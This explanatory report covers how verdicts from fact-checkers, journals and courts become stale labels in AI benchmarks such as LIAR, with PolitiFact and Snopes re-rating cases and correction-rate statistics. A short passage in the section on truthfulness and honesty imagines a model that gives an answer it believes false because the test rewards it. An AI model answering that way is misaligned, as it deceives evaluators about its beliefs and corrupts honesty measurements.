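# Revised and retracted verdicts in AI evaluation datasets

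## How an institution's verdict becomes a test label

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers measure AI systems. Each item has a stored answer, called the label, and a system's score is usually the share of items on which its output matches the label. Benchmark builders can work out the labels for arithmetic questions themselves. When the question is whether a senator told the truth, a drug works or a statute is constitutional, they often copy the published judgment, or verdict, of an institution that decides such questions, such as a fact-checking newsroom, a journal, a medical review body or a court.

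Fact-checkers change ratings, journals retract papers and courts overrule earlier decisions, but the copy of the verdict in a dataset normally stays the same. A frozen label is one that dataset builders copied once and never checked against the institution again. It becomes a stale label when it no longer matches the institution's current verdict or the current facts. How easily a label becomes stale, and whether anyone can notice, depends on what information is lost when the verdict is copied into the dataset.

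### Why builders borrow verdicts

LIAR is a dataset of short political statements for training and testing programs that detect fake news. Wang (2017) introduced it in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* because existing collections were far too small for machine learning. One held 221 statements and another held 300 rumours. Researchers had also paid non-experts to write deceptive text, but Wang objected that a program trained on invented lies may do badly on real ones. PolitiFact, a Pulitzer Prize-winning American fact-checking site, had ten years of real statements, each with a rating, a long written analysis and links to the evidence. Wang took 12,836 of these statements and used PolitiFact's ratings as the labels.

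Borrowing a verdict saves a lot of expert work. Wang notes that such a verdict "requires extensive training in journalism". *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) describes fact-checking as work in which several professionals often revise their assessments until they agree. Soprano's experiments suggest that dataset builders could also use non-experts, whose judgments often agreed with those of experts. But a borrowed verdict also brings authority, because a builder who marks a politician's statement as false can cite PolitiFact's published reasoning instead of defending a private opinion.

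Once the labels are in place, scoring is mechanical. Wang used 10,269 statements for training, 1,284 for tuning and 1,283 for the test. With six possible labels, a program that always gave the most common one matched 20.8 percent of the test labels, and Wang's best model matched 27.4 percent. Researchers have since tested large language models in the same way. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues tested several Llama 3 models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to January 2024 in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025). They call manual fact-checking slow and expensive, which is the reason both for automating it and for reusing fact-checkers' existing work.

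### From a press release to a dataset row

On 30 August 2010 the Republican Party of Texas sent out an e-mail saying that Jim Dunnam, a Democratic state legislator, "has not lived in the district he represents for years now." PolitiFact began its interviews the next day and published its article, *Republican Party says Democratic House leader, Jim Dunnam, has not lived in …* (Selby, 2010), on 6 September. The article reported that Dunnam owned two houses, one outside the district in a school zone the family wanted for the children, and one inside it that he claimed as a homestead for tax purposes. The party's evidence was a handful of photographs taken from the road, showing cars outside one house and none outside the other. Selby interviewed Dunnam twice and asked the county and the school district, but could not establish where Dunnam stayed most often. The article concluded that the statement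 had an element of truth but that "more than that isn't proven", and rated it Barely True.

That was one of six ratings on PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter, which at the time were True, Mostly True, Half True, Barely True, False and Pants on Fire (for claims both inaccurate and ridiculous). The writer of an article only recommends a rating. *Principles of PolitiFact Florida and the Truth-O-Meter* (Adair, 2011) says that across the state sites, a panel of at least three editors reviewed the edited article and determined the rating. Angie Drobnic Holan, a later editor of PolitiFact, told the American Press Institute that the panel votes and that its members sometimes disagree, for example over whether a claim is Half True or Mostly True. A label in a dataset may therefore reflect a split vote.

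Wang collected the statements through PolitiFact's API, which lets programs request records directly instead of scraping web pages. In a copy of LIAR on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, the Dunnam claim is record 2342.json. The row has the sentence, the label "barely-true", a subject, the speaker, the state, the party, the words "a press release", and five counts of the speaker's past ratings. The dataset's documentation page on Hugging Face lists fourteen fields, none of them for the date of the statement, the date of the ruling or the address of the article. The row also omits the two houses, the photographs and the unanswered question of where Dunnam actually lived.

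Wang checked the labels against a random sample of the analysis reports. Agreement with PolitiFact's reporters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This is decent evidence that the labels were reasonable when they were copied, but it doesn't cover anything PolitiFact did afterwards.

One trace of earlier changes survives in the subject tags of a statement by Ted Cruz about federal regulation of toilet seats. The tags include "corrections-and-updates", which is apparently PolitiFact's marker for articles it has amended. The row does not show what the amendment was or whether it changed the rating.

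### Four reasons a label stops being right

Sometimes the institution made a mistake. A party mailer claimed that Rob Cornilles, a Republican candidate for Congress, had endorsements from Democratic, Republican and independent mayors, and PolitiFact Oregon rated the claim true. Five days later it reversed the ruling and wrote "we were wrong", as iMediaEthics reported in *PolitiFact Oregon Reverses a Ruling, Corrects Claim about Party Endorsement*. A label collected during those five days would have been wrong from the start, and a dataset builder could correct it by rechecking the page.

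It is not always clear, though, whether a revised verdict corrects a mistake or reflects a change of mind. In February 2012 PolitiFact rated a claim by Senator Marco Rubio Mostly True, heard from many readers who disagreed, and moved it to Half True. According to the editor's note in Mediaite's *PolitiFact Re-Evaluates Marco Rubio Ruling, Changes ‘Mostly True’ To ‘Half True’*, more reporting played a part, but the argument was mostly about whether to judge Rubio's literal words or the underlying point. It is hard to call the first label an error like the Oregon one, because neighbouring ratings on a six-point scale are close enough that competent editors could choose either.

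New evidence can change the basis for a verdict that was sound when the editors reached it. In June 2015 Donald Trump, announcing his presidential run, said that US gross domestic product in the last quarter "was below zero", and added that it is never below zero. Jacobson (2015), in *Donald Trump gets claim about U.S. GDP doubly wrong*, rated this Pants on Fire. Growth in the first quarter of 2015 had been negative, at an annual rate of minus 0.7 percent, but Jacobson counted 42 shrinking quarters since 1947, so "never" was wrong. Jacobson also warned that the government might revise the latest figure to above zero. By March 2016, a table in Qiu (2016), in *No, GDP growth was not zero, as Donald Trump said in Miami GOP debate*, listed growth for the same quarter as plus 0.6 percent.

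The rating clearly still holds, since 41 bad quarters refute "never" as well as 42 do. But the one part of Trump's statement that was right in June 2015 is wrong on the later figures. Jacobson's count of 42 included that quarter, so it is too high by one if nothing else changed. Qiu's article repeats the 42 below a table that no longer supports it. Wang's paper prints Trump's claim as a sample item from LIAR, with the 42 in the justification.

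Later events can also make a sound verdict look wrong. In March 2018 Ted Cruz said that Beto O'Rourke, then his opponent for the Senate, "wants to take our guns", and PolitiFact Texas rated the claim False. At the time, O'Rourke wanted to ban new sales of assault rifles but did not support making owners give up the ones they had. After mass shootings in El Paso and the Odessa area, O'Rourke changed position and promised in a September 2019 presidential debate to take people's AR-15s. Cruz then mocked PolitiFact on Twitter for the old rating. Holan (2019), in *Sen. Ted Cruz targets PolitiFact; here’s our response*, replied that the rating would stand because O'Rourke's new position did not change what was true in 2018.

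Finally, the institution can change its scale. On 27 July 2011 PolitiFact renamed Barely True as Mostly False. Adair (2011) explained in *A change in the meter* that many readers thought the old name put too much weight on "true" for statements with little truth in them. The national site had used the rating 267 times, for 13 percent of its rulings. The definition stayed the same: the statement contains an element of truth but "ignores critical facts that ...". *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) has the same wording as the principles from before the change. PolitiFact also put the new name on old articles, with a note giving the original rating, and Selby's article on Dunnam now ends with such a note.

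LIAR still uses the label "barely-true", although it appeared almost six years after PolitiFact renamed that rating. The old name is even on claims that PolitiFact rated long after the change, including a remark by Trump about plans for a border wall. Wang's paper does not explain why.

This was harmless for the programs of 2017, which treated the six names as arbitrary codes. A language model, however, processes the names as words. Given a choice between "half-true" and "barely-true" without the definitions, it may well interpret "barely-true" more generously than PolitiFact meant it, the same problem readers had complained about. The name also matters when someone reduces the scale to fewer labels. Sahitaj and colleagues, whose collection has the newer name, grouped Mostly False with False in their two-label version. A builder who had only the word "barely-true" could easily group the same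 claims with the true ones.

Other labels were wrong from the start because of something the dataset's builder did. PolitiFact also runs a Flip-O-Meter, which rates whether a politician has been consistent on an issue and, as Adair stresses, doesn't judge whether changing position is good or bad. Wang merged its three ratings into the truth scale, so that Full Flop became false, Half Flip became half-true and No Flip became true. Under this rule, a falsehood that a politician has repeated consistently for twenty years would be labeled true. Some Flip-O-Meter entries are also not assertions. Holan's entry on the Florida politician Charlie Crist reads "On the economic stimulus" and is rated Half Flip, so Wang's rule would label such an entry a half-true statement. Wrong labels of any cause are called label noise, and stale labels are the part of it that grows with time.

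### What the missing date does

Whether a label is right depends on when someone made the claim, when the institution judged it, when the dataset's builder copied the label, and when a researcher tests a model against it. For the Dunnam claim, these dates are 30 August 2010, 6 September 2010, some day before LIAR's publication in May 2017, and any day since. Some benchmarks state a reference time, the date as of which their labels are meant to be correct, but LIAR does not.

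PolitiFact's rule, in Adair's words, is that its rulings depend on "when a statement was made and on the information available at that time." Practice is slightly looser, since Selby interviewed Dunnam one and three days after the party's e-mail, but the rule still fixes the reference time to within days. A PolitiFact verdict therefore rates a claim as of a particular date. LIAR includes the claim and the rating but not that date. Without it, a finding about August 2010 is not tied to any time, and a reader or a model will naturally treat it as a finding about the present.

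Losing the date affects some claims more than others. On 20 September 2009, Barack Obama said of a baseball team that "Mathematically, the White Sox can still get in the playoffs", and *Obama says White Sox can still make the playoffs* (Adair, 2009) rated the claim True the same day. That verdict stays correct only if the date is kept with it, because the sentence is true in some weeks of some seasons and false in the rest. LIAR contains many similar claims. One row reads "Says Paul Ryan is still endorsing Trump", with the label "true". Another has almost 100,000 people leaving Puerto Rico "last year", with the label "mostly-true" and no indication of the year. In a third, Senator Kelly Ayotte compares the debt added under George W. Bush with the debt added under Obama, who was still in office, so his total was still growing. A model with broad knowledge can often guess the period from the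 names, but it is then answering a harder question than PolitiFact's editors did, and its wrong answers don't show whether it mistook the date or the facts.

Because of the timing rule, revisiting the source catches only some stale labels. If PolitiFact made a mistake, it should correct its page, and a second look will find the correction. But if O'Rourke changes position, the rule leaves the page as it is. The label then matches PolitiFact's current verdict but not the current facts, and only the date would reveal the mismatch. LIAR2, a later dataset on Hugging Face, does have a date column, and it also uses "mostly_false".

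### Changed verdicts, truthfulness and honesty

Verdicts change in several ways, and each leaves a dataset builder with different options for the label. A re-rating replaces one rating with another for the same claim, as when Rubio's went from Mostly True to Half True. In a withdrawal, the institution removes its verdict without replacing it, as PolitiFact did in 2021 with a rating on the claim that a Wuhan laboratory had created the coronavirus. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper, such as the one *The Lancet* issued in 2010 for Andrew Wakefield's study linking a childhood vaccine to autism. In a supersession, a body with the authority to do so replaces a ruling, guideline or review with a later one. For example, the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, rejecting for public education the "separate but equal" doctrine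 it had accepted in 1896.

A re-rating or supersession gives the dataset builder a new verdict to copy, but a withdrawal or retraction does not. Reversing the old label would usually be a mistake in those cases, because a paper can be withdrawn or retracted without its conclusion being false. The builder has to delete the item or find a way to mark it as unresolved. Either change makes the benchmark a slightly different test, so scores from before and after are comparable only with versioning, the practice of keeping numbered, dated copies of a dataset.

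Stale labels also make it harder to measure whether a model is truthful, meaning that what it says matches the facts, and whether it is honest, meaning that it says what it believes. Suppose a test asks whether the US economy shrank in the first quarter of 2015, and its label, from June of that year, is yes. A model that has learned only the early figures and answers yes is honest but not truthful, and it gets the point. A model that has learned the revised figures and answers no is both honest and truthful, but it loses the point. A third model that has learned the revised figures but answers yes because the test rewards that answer is neither, and it gets the same score as the first.

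## Fact-checks whose ratings were changed or withdrawn

A fact-checker who receives new evidence or a complaint about an old rating can replace the rating, withdraw it, or defend it by reviewing it and publicly deciding to keep it. What a dataset builder later copies depends on that decision and on what the fact-checker does with the old web page. PolitiFact's changes are fairly easy to follow because it often moves the old article to an archive page instead of deleting it.

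### Hillary Clinton's e-mails

On 2 July 2016 FBI agents interviewed Hillary Clinton about the private e-mail server she had used as secretary of state. Hours later she told NBC's Chuck Todd that she "never received nor sent any material that was marked classified". The next day Carroll (2016) rated this Half True in *Clinton's claim she never received nor sent material marked classified*. Government officials had said that none of the e-mails made public carried classification markings when they were sent. But Carroll thought Clinton's wording avoided a bigger question of whether secret information had passed through the server without a marking.

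On 5 July the FBI director, James Comey, announced that a "very small number" of the e-mails did have markings. PolitiFact at first kept the rating and added a paragraph to the article citing its timing rule. According to iMediaEthics' *Why PolitiFact Changed its Hillary Clinton Classified E-mails Fact Check*, PolitiFact did not disclose this update to readers. More editors then joined the discussion, and on 6 July PolitiFact published a new article, *FBI findings tear holes in Hillary Clinton's email defense* (Carroll, 2016), with the rating False.

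Carroll's reason was that Clinton had the evidence in her own e-mails, even though PolitiFact could not have had it on 3 July. Holan told iMediaEthics that this was an exception, and that it would make little sense to keep updating checks that are years old. The exception could be very large, though, because politicians often know things that reporters learn only later. The day after the new article, Comey testified that three e-mails had a "(c)" in the text but no classification header, so Clinton may well not have realised what they contained. The testimony weakens the argument about what she knew, but her statement was still wrong. PolitiFact added a note about the testimony but kept the rating at False.

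This claim would be labelled "half-true" in a dataset scraped on 4 July and "false" in one scraped a week later. A careless scrape could easily include both labels. The archived article still includes the sentence "This claim will remain rated Half True", although a note above it links to the new rating. The archived article dates the interview to 3 July on "Meet the Press", while the new article dates the same interview to 2 July on MSNBC, so a program that looks for duplicates by speaker and date would miss the match. The new label also applies to a statement made on 2 July but rests on evidence that the public first saw on 5 July.

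In September 2022 Clinton tweeted "I had zero emails that were classified", and PolitiFact rated the claim Half True. This seems bolder than the 2016 claim, which was only about classification markings. PolitiFact noted that the State and Justice Departments had published more findings since then, and it cited its earlier False rating without changing it. A dataset with both ratings would therefore label the bolder claim as more accurate.

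### A mayor, a private plane and a hard hat

An Oregon Republican Party mailer listed endorsements of Rob Cornilles from "Independent, Democratic and Republican" mayors. PolitiFact Oregon took the capital "I" to mean a member of the Independent Party of Oregon, and rated the claim True on 18 January 2012 after Michael Cape, the mayor of Amity, said by e-mail that he belonged to that party. Cape was in fact registered with no party, and Har (2012) changed the ruling to False on 23 January in *Has Rob Cornilles locked up endorsements from Independent, Democratic and Republican mayors?* The Republican Party replied that it had meant small-i independents, and Har agreed that the claim would have been accurate with a small "i".

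PolitiFact's *Latest Fact-checks on Oregon Republican Party* lists the claim only once, so someone building a dataset from that list after the change would see only the new ruling. The new label can still become incorrect in the dataset, because some language-processing programs convert all text to lower case as a first step, and by Har's reasoning the lower-case sentence is accurate.

In October 2018 the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned campaign group, ran an advertisement in which Senator Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat, seemed to say that normal people can afford private planes. PolitiFact's *Original version of fact-check of Senate Leadership Fund ad about Claire McCaskill* (2018) rated the advertisement's claim False at 3:15 p.m. on 16 October. PolitiFact had found only an 18-second clip of the meeting where she made the remark, and it assumed that the man she was answering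 meant commercial flights. It then received a longer video, which showed that the man was an airport manager talking about private flying. Within hours PolitiFact tweeted "We have unpublished it for now" (Washington Free Beacon, 2018).

The next day Jacobson apologised for the error and rated the claim Half True in *Did Claire McCaskill say normal people can afford a private plane?* (2018). McCaskill had said the words, but the advertisement had cut the manager's lead-in and the audience's laughter. Jacobson also took "normal people" to mean normal users of private planes. Republican critics thought the new rating was still too hard on the advertisement. One cited the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, which had concluded that McCaskill was generally agreeing that a normal person can afford to fly privately.

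This claim is in CIMPLE Explorer, a public database that the research institute EURECOM built from a large collection of fact-checks. The entry is dated 17 October 2018 and has the verdict "uncertain", with no record of the earlier False rating. "Uncertain" is apparently CIMPLE's translation of Half True. It is a poor translation, because Jacobson had the full video by then and was not in doubt about what McCaskill had said.

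CIMPLE also has entries for two claims that Snopes, an American fact-checking website, re-rated in 2024. In January of that year, President Joe Biden posed in a hard hat with construction workers in Wisconsin, and people on social media said he had it on backwards. Snopes (2024) compared photographs of the hat, found that the brim faced forward, and rated the claim False. Many readers objected that the hat's owner had set up the inner straps to wear the brim at the back, so the tightening knob was on Biden's forehead. Snopes changed the rating to True on 27 January, according to The Blaze, a conservative outlet. "We find these arguments sound," Snopes' editors wrote in a note quoted in Fox News' *Social media stunned after Snopes fact-check reversal on President Biden's backwards hardhat*. The editors had changed their minds about what "backwards" means for a hard hat, without any decisive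 new photograph.

CIMPLE Explorer lists this claim as "credible", which matches the new rating, but gives the date as 26 January, when Snopes still rated it False. Anyone who used the entry to find Snopes's rating on that date would get the wrong one.

The other entry, by contrast, is apparently out of date. In April 2024 Snopes rated a claim about the contents of a diary stolen from Ashley Biden, the president's daughter, as Unproven, because no source had authenticated the pages that a blog had published. On 29 April Snopes changed the rating to True, citing a letter in which Ashley Biden told a New York judge that "my personal journal can be viewed online". The entry in CIMPLE Explorer is dated 5 April and still has the verdict "not verifiable".

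Replacing that verdict with "true" would be risky because the letter confirms that the journal is hers, while the claim stored in CIMPLE is about what the journal describes. She also wrote in the letter that others "grossly misinterpret" her words. The fact-checking team VERIFY added the letter to its article, THV11's *No, the DOJ has not confirmed the contents of Ashley Biden's diary* (2024), but kept its answer of "No" because the article addressed the narrower question of whether the Justice Department had confirmed the contents, which a private letter could not establish.

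CIMPLE lists two Snopes claims from the same year, one with its new verdict and the other with its old verdict. Neither entry includes a collection date.

### Ratings that disappeared

Li-Meng Yan, a virologist formerly at the University of Hong Kong, told the television host Tucker Carlson on 15 September 2020 that the coronavirus was "a man-made virus created in the lab". *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (Funke, 2020) rated the claim Pants on Fire the next day. Funke argued mainly that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation, and cited a group of scientists writing in a *Nature* journal and several public health authorities. The article also reported that non-profit groups linked to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, had backed Yan's research.

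PolitiFact withdrew the rating on 17 May 2021. Its editors wrote that the assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus was "now more widely disputed", and that they were removing the article from their database "pending a more thorough review". They considered Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". The archived page has no new rating. RealClearInvestigations complained that the editors did not explain why they had believed their original sources so firmly. The complaint is reasonable, because a claim can lack evidence without deserving a Pants on Fire rating. But the editors did not endorse Yan's claim, and a dataset builder who changed the label to "true" would be assigning a verdict that PolitiFact never gave.

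On the same day, PolitiFact added a similar note to *No, Dr. Anthony Fauci did not fund research tied to COVID-19 'creation'* (Kim, 2021) but kept the rating of False, "that dispute notwithstanding". The two decisions are compatible only if PolitiFact had separate grounds for rejecting the claim about Fauci's funding, because whether anyone made the virus in a laboratory was equally open in both cases.

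A dataset scraped before May 2021 would list Yan's claim as "pants on fire". At the article's original address, PolitiFact removed the rating from the top but left Funke's last line, "We rate it Pants on Fire!" A later scrape of PolitiFact's database returns no rating for this claim, while a scrape of the article's text returns the withdrawn one. If a dataset combines several fact-checkers, deleting PolitiFact's rating leaves the others in place. For example, Newswise's *Does a New Study Give Evidence that the Coronavirus Was Made*, based on reporting by *Newsweek*, rates as false a version of Yan's claim that includes the accusation that China released the virus intentionally.

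PolitiFact has also withdrawn a favourable rating. On 20 July 2014 John Kerry, then secretary of state, said of Syria that "we got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out". Greenberg (2014), in *Kerry*, rated this Mostly True the same day. International inspectors had announced that the last of the chemicals identified for removal had left the country, but had not yet visited two declared sites.

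On 4 April 2017 a suspected chemical attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun. The next day PolitiFact pulled its article rating Kerry's claim about Syria's chemical weapons and replaced it with one that had no rating. Greenberg (2017), in *Revisiting the Obama track record on Syria's chemical weapons*, wrote that there were now "many unanswered questions", but also that "subsequent events have proved Kerry wrong". It is therefore unclear why PolitiFact withdrew the rating instead of changing it to False. Greenberg also restated the timing rule, under which the old rating should have stayed.

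The withdrawal was incomplete. Aaron Sharockman, a PolitiFact editor, had included the Kerry check in a round-up of that Sunday's talk shows, which still contains the sentence "As such, Kerry's claim rates Mostly True." PolitiFact was more thorough in the Clinton case, adding a line about the re-rating to a related story of 5 July 2016.

PolitiFact sometimes withdraws articles that never had a rating. On 20 October 2023 it published a story with Poynter, the journalism institute that owns it, about how politicians and news outlets had spread what the headline called an "uncorroborated report of beheaded babies" after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October. The Committee for Accuracy in Middle East Reporting and Analysis, a media watchdog group, objected on 8 November that the reporters had overlooked published comments by Israeli military spokespeople and an emergency worker. Sanders (2023),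 in *PolitiFact's coverage of beheaded babies*, agreed that the reporters should have included the comments. PolitiFact archived the story and wrote a new one. Neither version had a rating, so a dataset of ratings would include neither. A dataset of article texts scraped before 21 November would contain the incomplete story, and its builder could not find the problem by comparing labels.

### Ratings that stood

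In August 2020 Michael Caputo, a health official in the Trump administration, tweeted that New York Governor Andrew Cuomo had "forced" nursing homes to take in patients with COVID-19 and "planted the seeds of infection that killed thousands". KFF Health News' *Is Cuomo Directive to Blame for Nursing Home COVID Deaths*, a joint check with PolitiFact, rated this Mostly False. State rules let nursing homes refuse patients they could not care for, though many homes believed they had no choice. Public health experts rejected the state's argument that Cuomo's policy had played no part in the deaths, but agreed that staff and visitors were probably the main source of infection.

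New York's attorney general then reported that the true death count in nursing homes might be 50 percent higher than the official one. The Federalist (2021), a conservative outlet, asked PolitiFact whether it would retract or revise the rating. On 16 February 2021, PolitiFact added a note saying it would not. Its original article had mentioned the possible undercount, and it had given the rating because Caputo's tweet suggested that the policy was "solely responsible" for the deaths. The Federalist objected that PolitiFact was still shielding Cuomo after one of his top aides had admitted withholding the figures.

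The fact-checkers were right that a higher death count does not show what caused the deaths. Their reading of the tweet is more questionable, because Caputo did not say that the policy was the only cause. Logically Facts, another fact-checking organisation, rated the same tweet "partly true", citing a new state figure of 9,056 recovering patients sent to nursing homes, against about 6,300 in the original article. A dataset scraped from PolitiFact at any date would have the label "mostly false". A builder who added Logically Facts would have two conflicting labels, and rechecking the sources would not resolve this, since neither organisation had changed its rating.

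In a debate on 7 October 2008, Barack Obama promised that people could keep their health plans. Holan (2008) rated the promise True in *Obama's plan expands existing system* because Obama was "accurately describing" his proposal. PolitiFact rated later versions of the promise Half True in 2009 and 2012. In autumn 2013, about 4 million Americans got letters cancelling their insurance, mostly because their plans did not meet the new law's standards. In *Lie of the Year*, Holan (2013) wrote that the promise had been "impossible to keep" and gave it PolitiFact's annual title for the most notable falsehood.

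PolitiFact did not change the earlier ratings. Holan and Bowers (2013) reported in *The most interesting reactions to the 2013 Lie of the Year* that many conservatives wanted PolitiFact to revise the two Half Trues. From the left, Joan McCarter of the website Daily Kos asked what had changed in a year, apart from the media coverage, to turn a Half True into the Lie of the Year.

Roy, in *PolitiFact Tries To Hide That It Rated 'Keep Your Health Plan' Promise*, pointed out that Holan's 2013 article cited the ratings from 2009 and 2012 but left out the True from 2008. Roy also argued that the main reasons people lost their plans were already in Obama's 2008 proposal, which would have barred insurers from charging sick people more and required every plan to cover a set of benefits. Holan answered on Twitter that the 2008 rating was "for a campaign proposal with NO mandate", meaning no legal duty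 to buy insurance. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quoted the tweet and replied that the mandate was not what made insurers cancel plans. Holan's article supports that reply, because it attributes the cancellations to the strict conditions under which old plans could continue. She did have a point about timing, however, because the government announced those conditions in June 2010, and nobody could have checked a campaign speech against them in 2008.

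PolitiFact still displays the True rating. A dataset of its ratings scraped at any time after 2012 would have one "true" and two "half-true" labels for nearly the same sentence. It would have no row for PolitiFact's harshest judgment, Lie of the Year, because that is a title and not a Truth-O-Meter rating. The 2008 row begins "Under Barack Obama's health care proposal", and a model that isn't given the date will probably interpret this as the law that Congress later passed.

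### Who finds the changes

Most of these cases are well known because someone had a reason to publicise them. iMediaEthics credited its tip about the Clinton re-rating to Zebra Fact Check and PolitiFact Bias, two websites that criticise PolitiFact. The committee that objected to the story about the attack on Israel regularly criticises Western news coverage. In the Washington Examiner's *PolitiFact is forced to retract a story*, a columnist counted two PolitiFact errors in favour of Democrats in one week of the 2018 campaign and expected more before the election. These critics had no reason to count the ratings that held up.

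It is hard to draw conclusions about bias from these changes. Clinton, Kerry, McCaskill and Joe Biden all had more favourable ratings before the change than after it, which could be because fact-checkers favoured Democrats or because conservative outlets did most of the searching for errors. In the Cornilles case, the correction went against Republicans, and iMediaEthics credited the tip that led to it to Blue Oregon, a progressive blog.

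The known cases also skew toward famous claims. Clinton was running for president, and millions of people could see Biden's hard hat. Much of a dataset like LIAR consists of statements by state legislators, local candidates and party press offices, which few people read closely even when they are new. Errors in those ratings may be just as common but go unnoticed, or they may be rarer because the claims are less contested. A collection of famous cases can't settle which. Fact-checkers also make some changes without disclosing them. iMediaEthics could show PolitiFact's undisclosed first update on Clinton because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had saved a copy and someone thought to compare the versions.

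## How often fact-checkers change their verdicts

The rate at which a fact-checker changes its verdicts is the number it has changed divided by the number it has published. The number published is usually easy to estimate from the fact-checker's archive. Few fact-checkers list their changed verdicts, but many keep a record of corrections, which is the nearest substitute. These records also include corrections to misspelt names and late replies from press offices, so someone has to read the entries to find the changed verdicts.

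### Corrections at 62 European organisations

In *Beyond compliance*, Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026) counted corrections published by members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. The network's code requires members to correct every mistake they know of, except typing and grammar errors, and to keep a public record of corrections. They found 1,555 corrections on the websites of 62 member organisations, dating from November 2013 to October 2025. Between 1 January 2024 and 15 October 2025, when all 62 were active members, they counted 490, or about 23 a month for the whole network.

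Three coders classified a random sample of 299 of those 490 corrections. In 171 cases (57 percent), the fact-checker had added or amended a fact without changing the conclusion, and in another 64 (21 percent) it had fixed spelling or style. Only 56 corrections (18.7 percent) changed the verdict or the method behind it. If that share holds for all 490, the network published about 92 such changes in 21 and a half months, or roughly four a month among 62 newsrooms. The coders agreed fairly well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they could read only six of the languages and used Google Translate for the rest, which probably made it harder to tell a revised conclusion from an added fact.

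Nineteen of the organisations, or 30.6 percent, published no corrections at all in that period, and twelve have published none since 2013. Almost all of them have a corrections policy, and 58 of the 62 invite readers to request corrections, so the machinery exists even where it has produced nothing. Among the organisations that do publish corrections, the rates differ enormously:

| Organisation | Country | Fact-checks | Published corrections | Corrections per 1,000 fact-checks |
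|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faktisk.no | Norway | 91 | 54 | 593 |
| CORRECTIV | Germany | 2,232 | 231 | 103 |
| AFP | France | 7,474 | 259 | 35 |
| dpa | Germany | 4,633 | 68 | 15 |
| Full Fact | United Kingdom | 8,212 | 72 | 9 |
| Lead Stories | United States | 21,842 | 40 | 2 |
| Polígrafo | Portugal | 11,563 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Teyit | Turkey | 5,887 | 0 | 0 |

These rates probably do not measure how often each newsroom gets things wrong. CORRECTIV and dpa are both German, but one publishes seven times as many corrections per fact-check as the other. The researchers found no corrections to Teyit's 5,887 fact-checks, probably because Teyit does not list corrections where they looked. Brautović and colleagues found that the number of fact-checks an organisation publishes explained only about 2 percent of the variation in rates. They suggest that differences in transparency, editorial routines, resources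 and journalistic culture could explain the rest.

Some of the variation also comes from how the researchers counted fact-checks. They used the total from each organisation's website, or from another source, such as a shared database of fact-checks, if that total was higher. CORRECTIV's website gave 255 fact-checks and the database gave 2,232. With the lower total, CORRECTIV would have appeared to correct nine of every ten fact-checks. Faktisk.no's extreme rate probably has a similar explanation, since few newsrooms could keep operating if they corrected more than half of what they published.

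### From corrections to changed verdicts

Fact-checkers probably publish fewer than 2 verdict changes per 1,000 fact-checks. Brautović and colleagues report a median of fewer than 10 corrections per 1,000 fact-checks, and ranking the 62 organisations by their published rates puts it at about 7.5. If 18.7 percent of corrections changed the verdict or its basis, a typical organisation publishes about 1.4 such changes per 1,000 fact-checks. The estimate rises slightly, to 1.9, when the whole network is pooled, with 1,555 corrections from about 156,000 fact-checks.

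This estimate is rough, mainly because the first calculation multiplies a median, which describes an organisation in the middle of the ranking, by 18.7 percent, which is a share of the corrections from all organisations together. Most of those corrections come from organisations with long lists, and AFP and CORRECTIV alone published almost a third of the 1,555 corrections. These two may list every small amendment, while an organisation with five corrections in ten years may have listed only the serious ones, in which case far more than 18.7 percent of its corrections would be new verdicts. Even if every correction were a new verdict, the median organisation would have changed only 7.5 verdicts per 1,000.

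The dates don't match either, because the 18.7 percent comes from corrections made in 2024 and 2025, while the rates go back as far as 2013. If an organisation began its list years after its first fact-check, its early work adds to the number of fact-checks but not to the number of corrections, so its rate is too low. A smaller problem is that the category of 56 may overcount changed verdicts, because it includes corrections that changed only the method.

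The estimate also counts only changes that a fact-checker admitted. It leaves out undisclosed edits, such as PolitiFact's first update on Hillary Clinton's e-mails, and mistakes that no one has noticed. Brautović and colleagues say their findings relate to openness about corrections, "not to the full volume of errors". The true rate of wrong verdicts could be several times higher than 2 per 1,000, but it cannot be measured from a corrections list.

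For a dataset, the timing of verdict changes matters as much as their number. The fact-checkers made 36.8 percent of the coded corrections within 24 hours of publication and 26.1 percent after seven days or more, sometimes several months later. A dataset builder who copies a verdict two weeks after publication will miss only the slowest changes. If verdict changes are as quick as other corrections, about a quarter of them come after the first week, so at most one label in 2,000 copied after that would become outdated through a published revision, or about six labels in a dataset the size of LIAR.

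But verdict changes may well take longer than spelling fixes. PolitiFact took one day to re-rate the advertisement about Claire McCaskill and three days to re-rate Clinton, but eight months to withdraw the rating on Li-Meng Yan and almost three years to withdraw the one on John Kerry. The figure also leaves out labels that became outdated without any change to the fact-checker's page, as with Beto O'Rourke and the AR-15s.

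The fact-checkers added all 299 corrections to the original articles, so a dataset builder who goes back to the sources will find them there. Working out what changed is harder. Only 46 percent of the notes gave both the wrong and the right information, and 20 percent gave only the right information. More than a third did not explain the cause of the error or update. Forty-nine of the 62 organisations did not clearly separate corrections from updates, so a program that searches for the word "updated" will mostly find pages whose verdict has not changed.

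### PolitiFact's 705 tagged fact-checks

PolitiFact tags articles that it has corrected or updated, and that tag remains in LIAR on Ted Cruz's statement about toilet seats. In August 2026, the scorecard on PolitiFact's *Corrections and Updates* page listed 705 fact-checks: 47 rated True, 76 Mostly True, 112 Half True, 118 Mostly False, 265 False and 87 Pants on Fire.

The size of the whole archive at that date is less certain. On its fifteenth anniversary, in August 2022, PolitiFact reported more than 22,000 fact-checks. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, downloaded 21,262 articles published up to the end of that month. They counted 10,710 from January 2016 onward, or about 134 a month. At that pace the archive would have reached almost 28,000 by August 2026, and the 705 tagged articles would be 2.5 percent of it.

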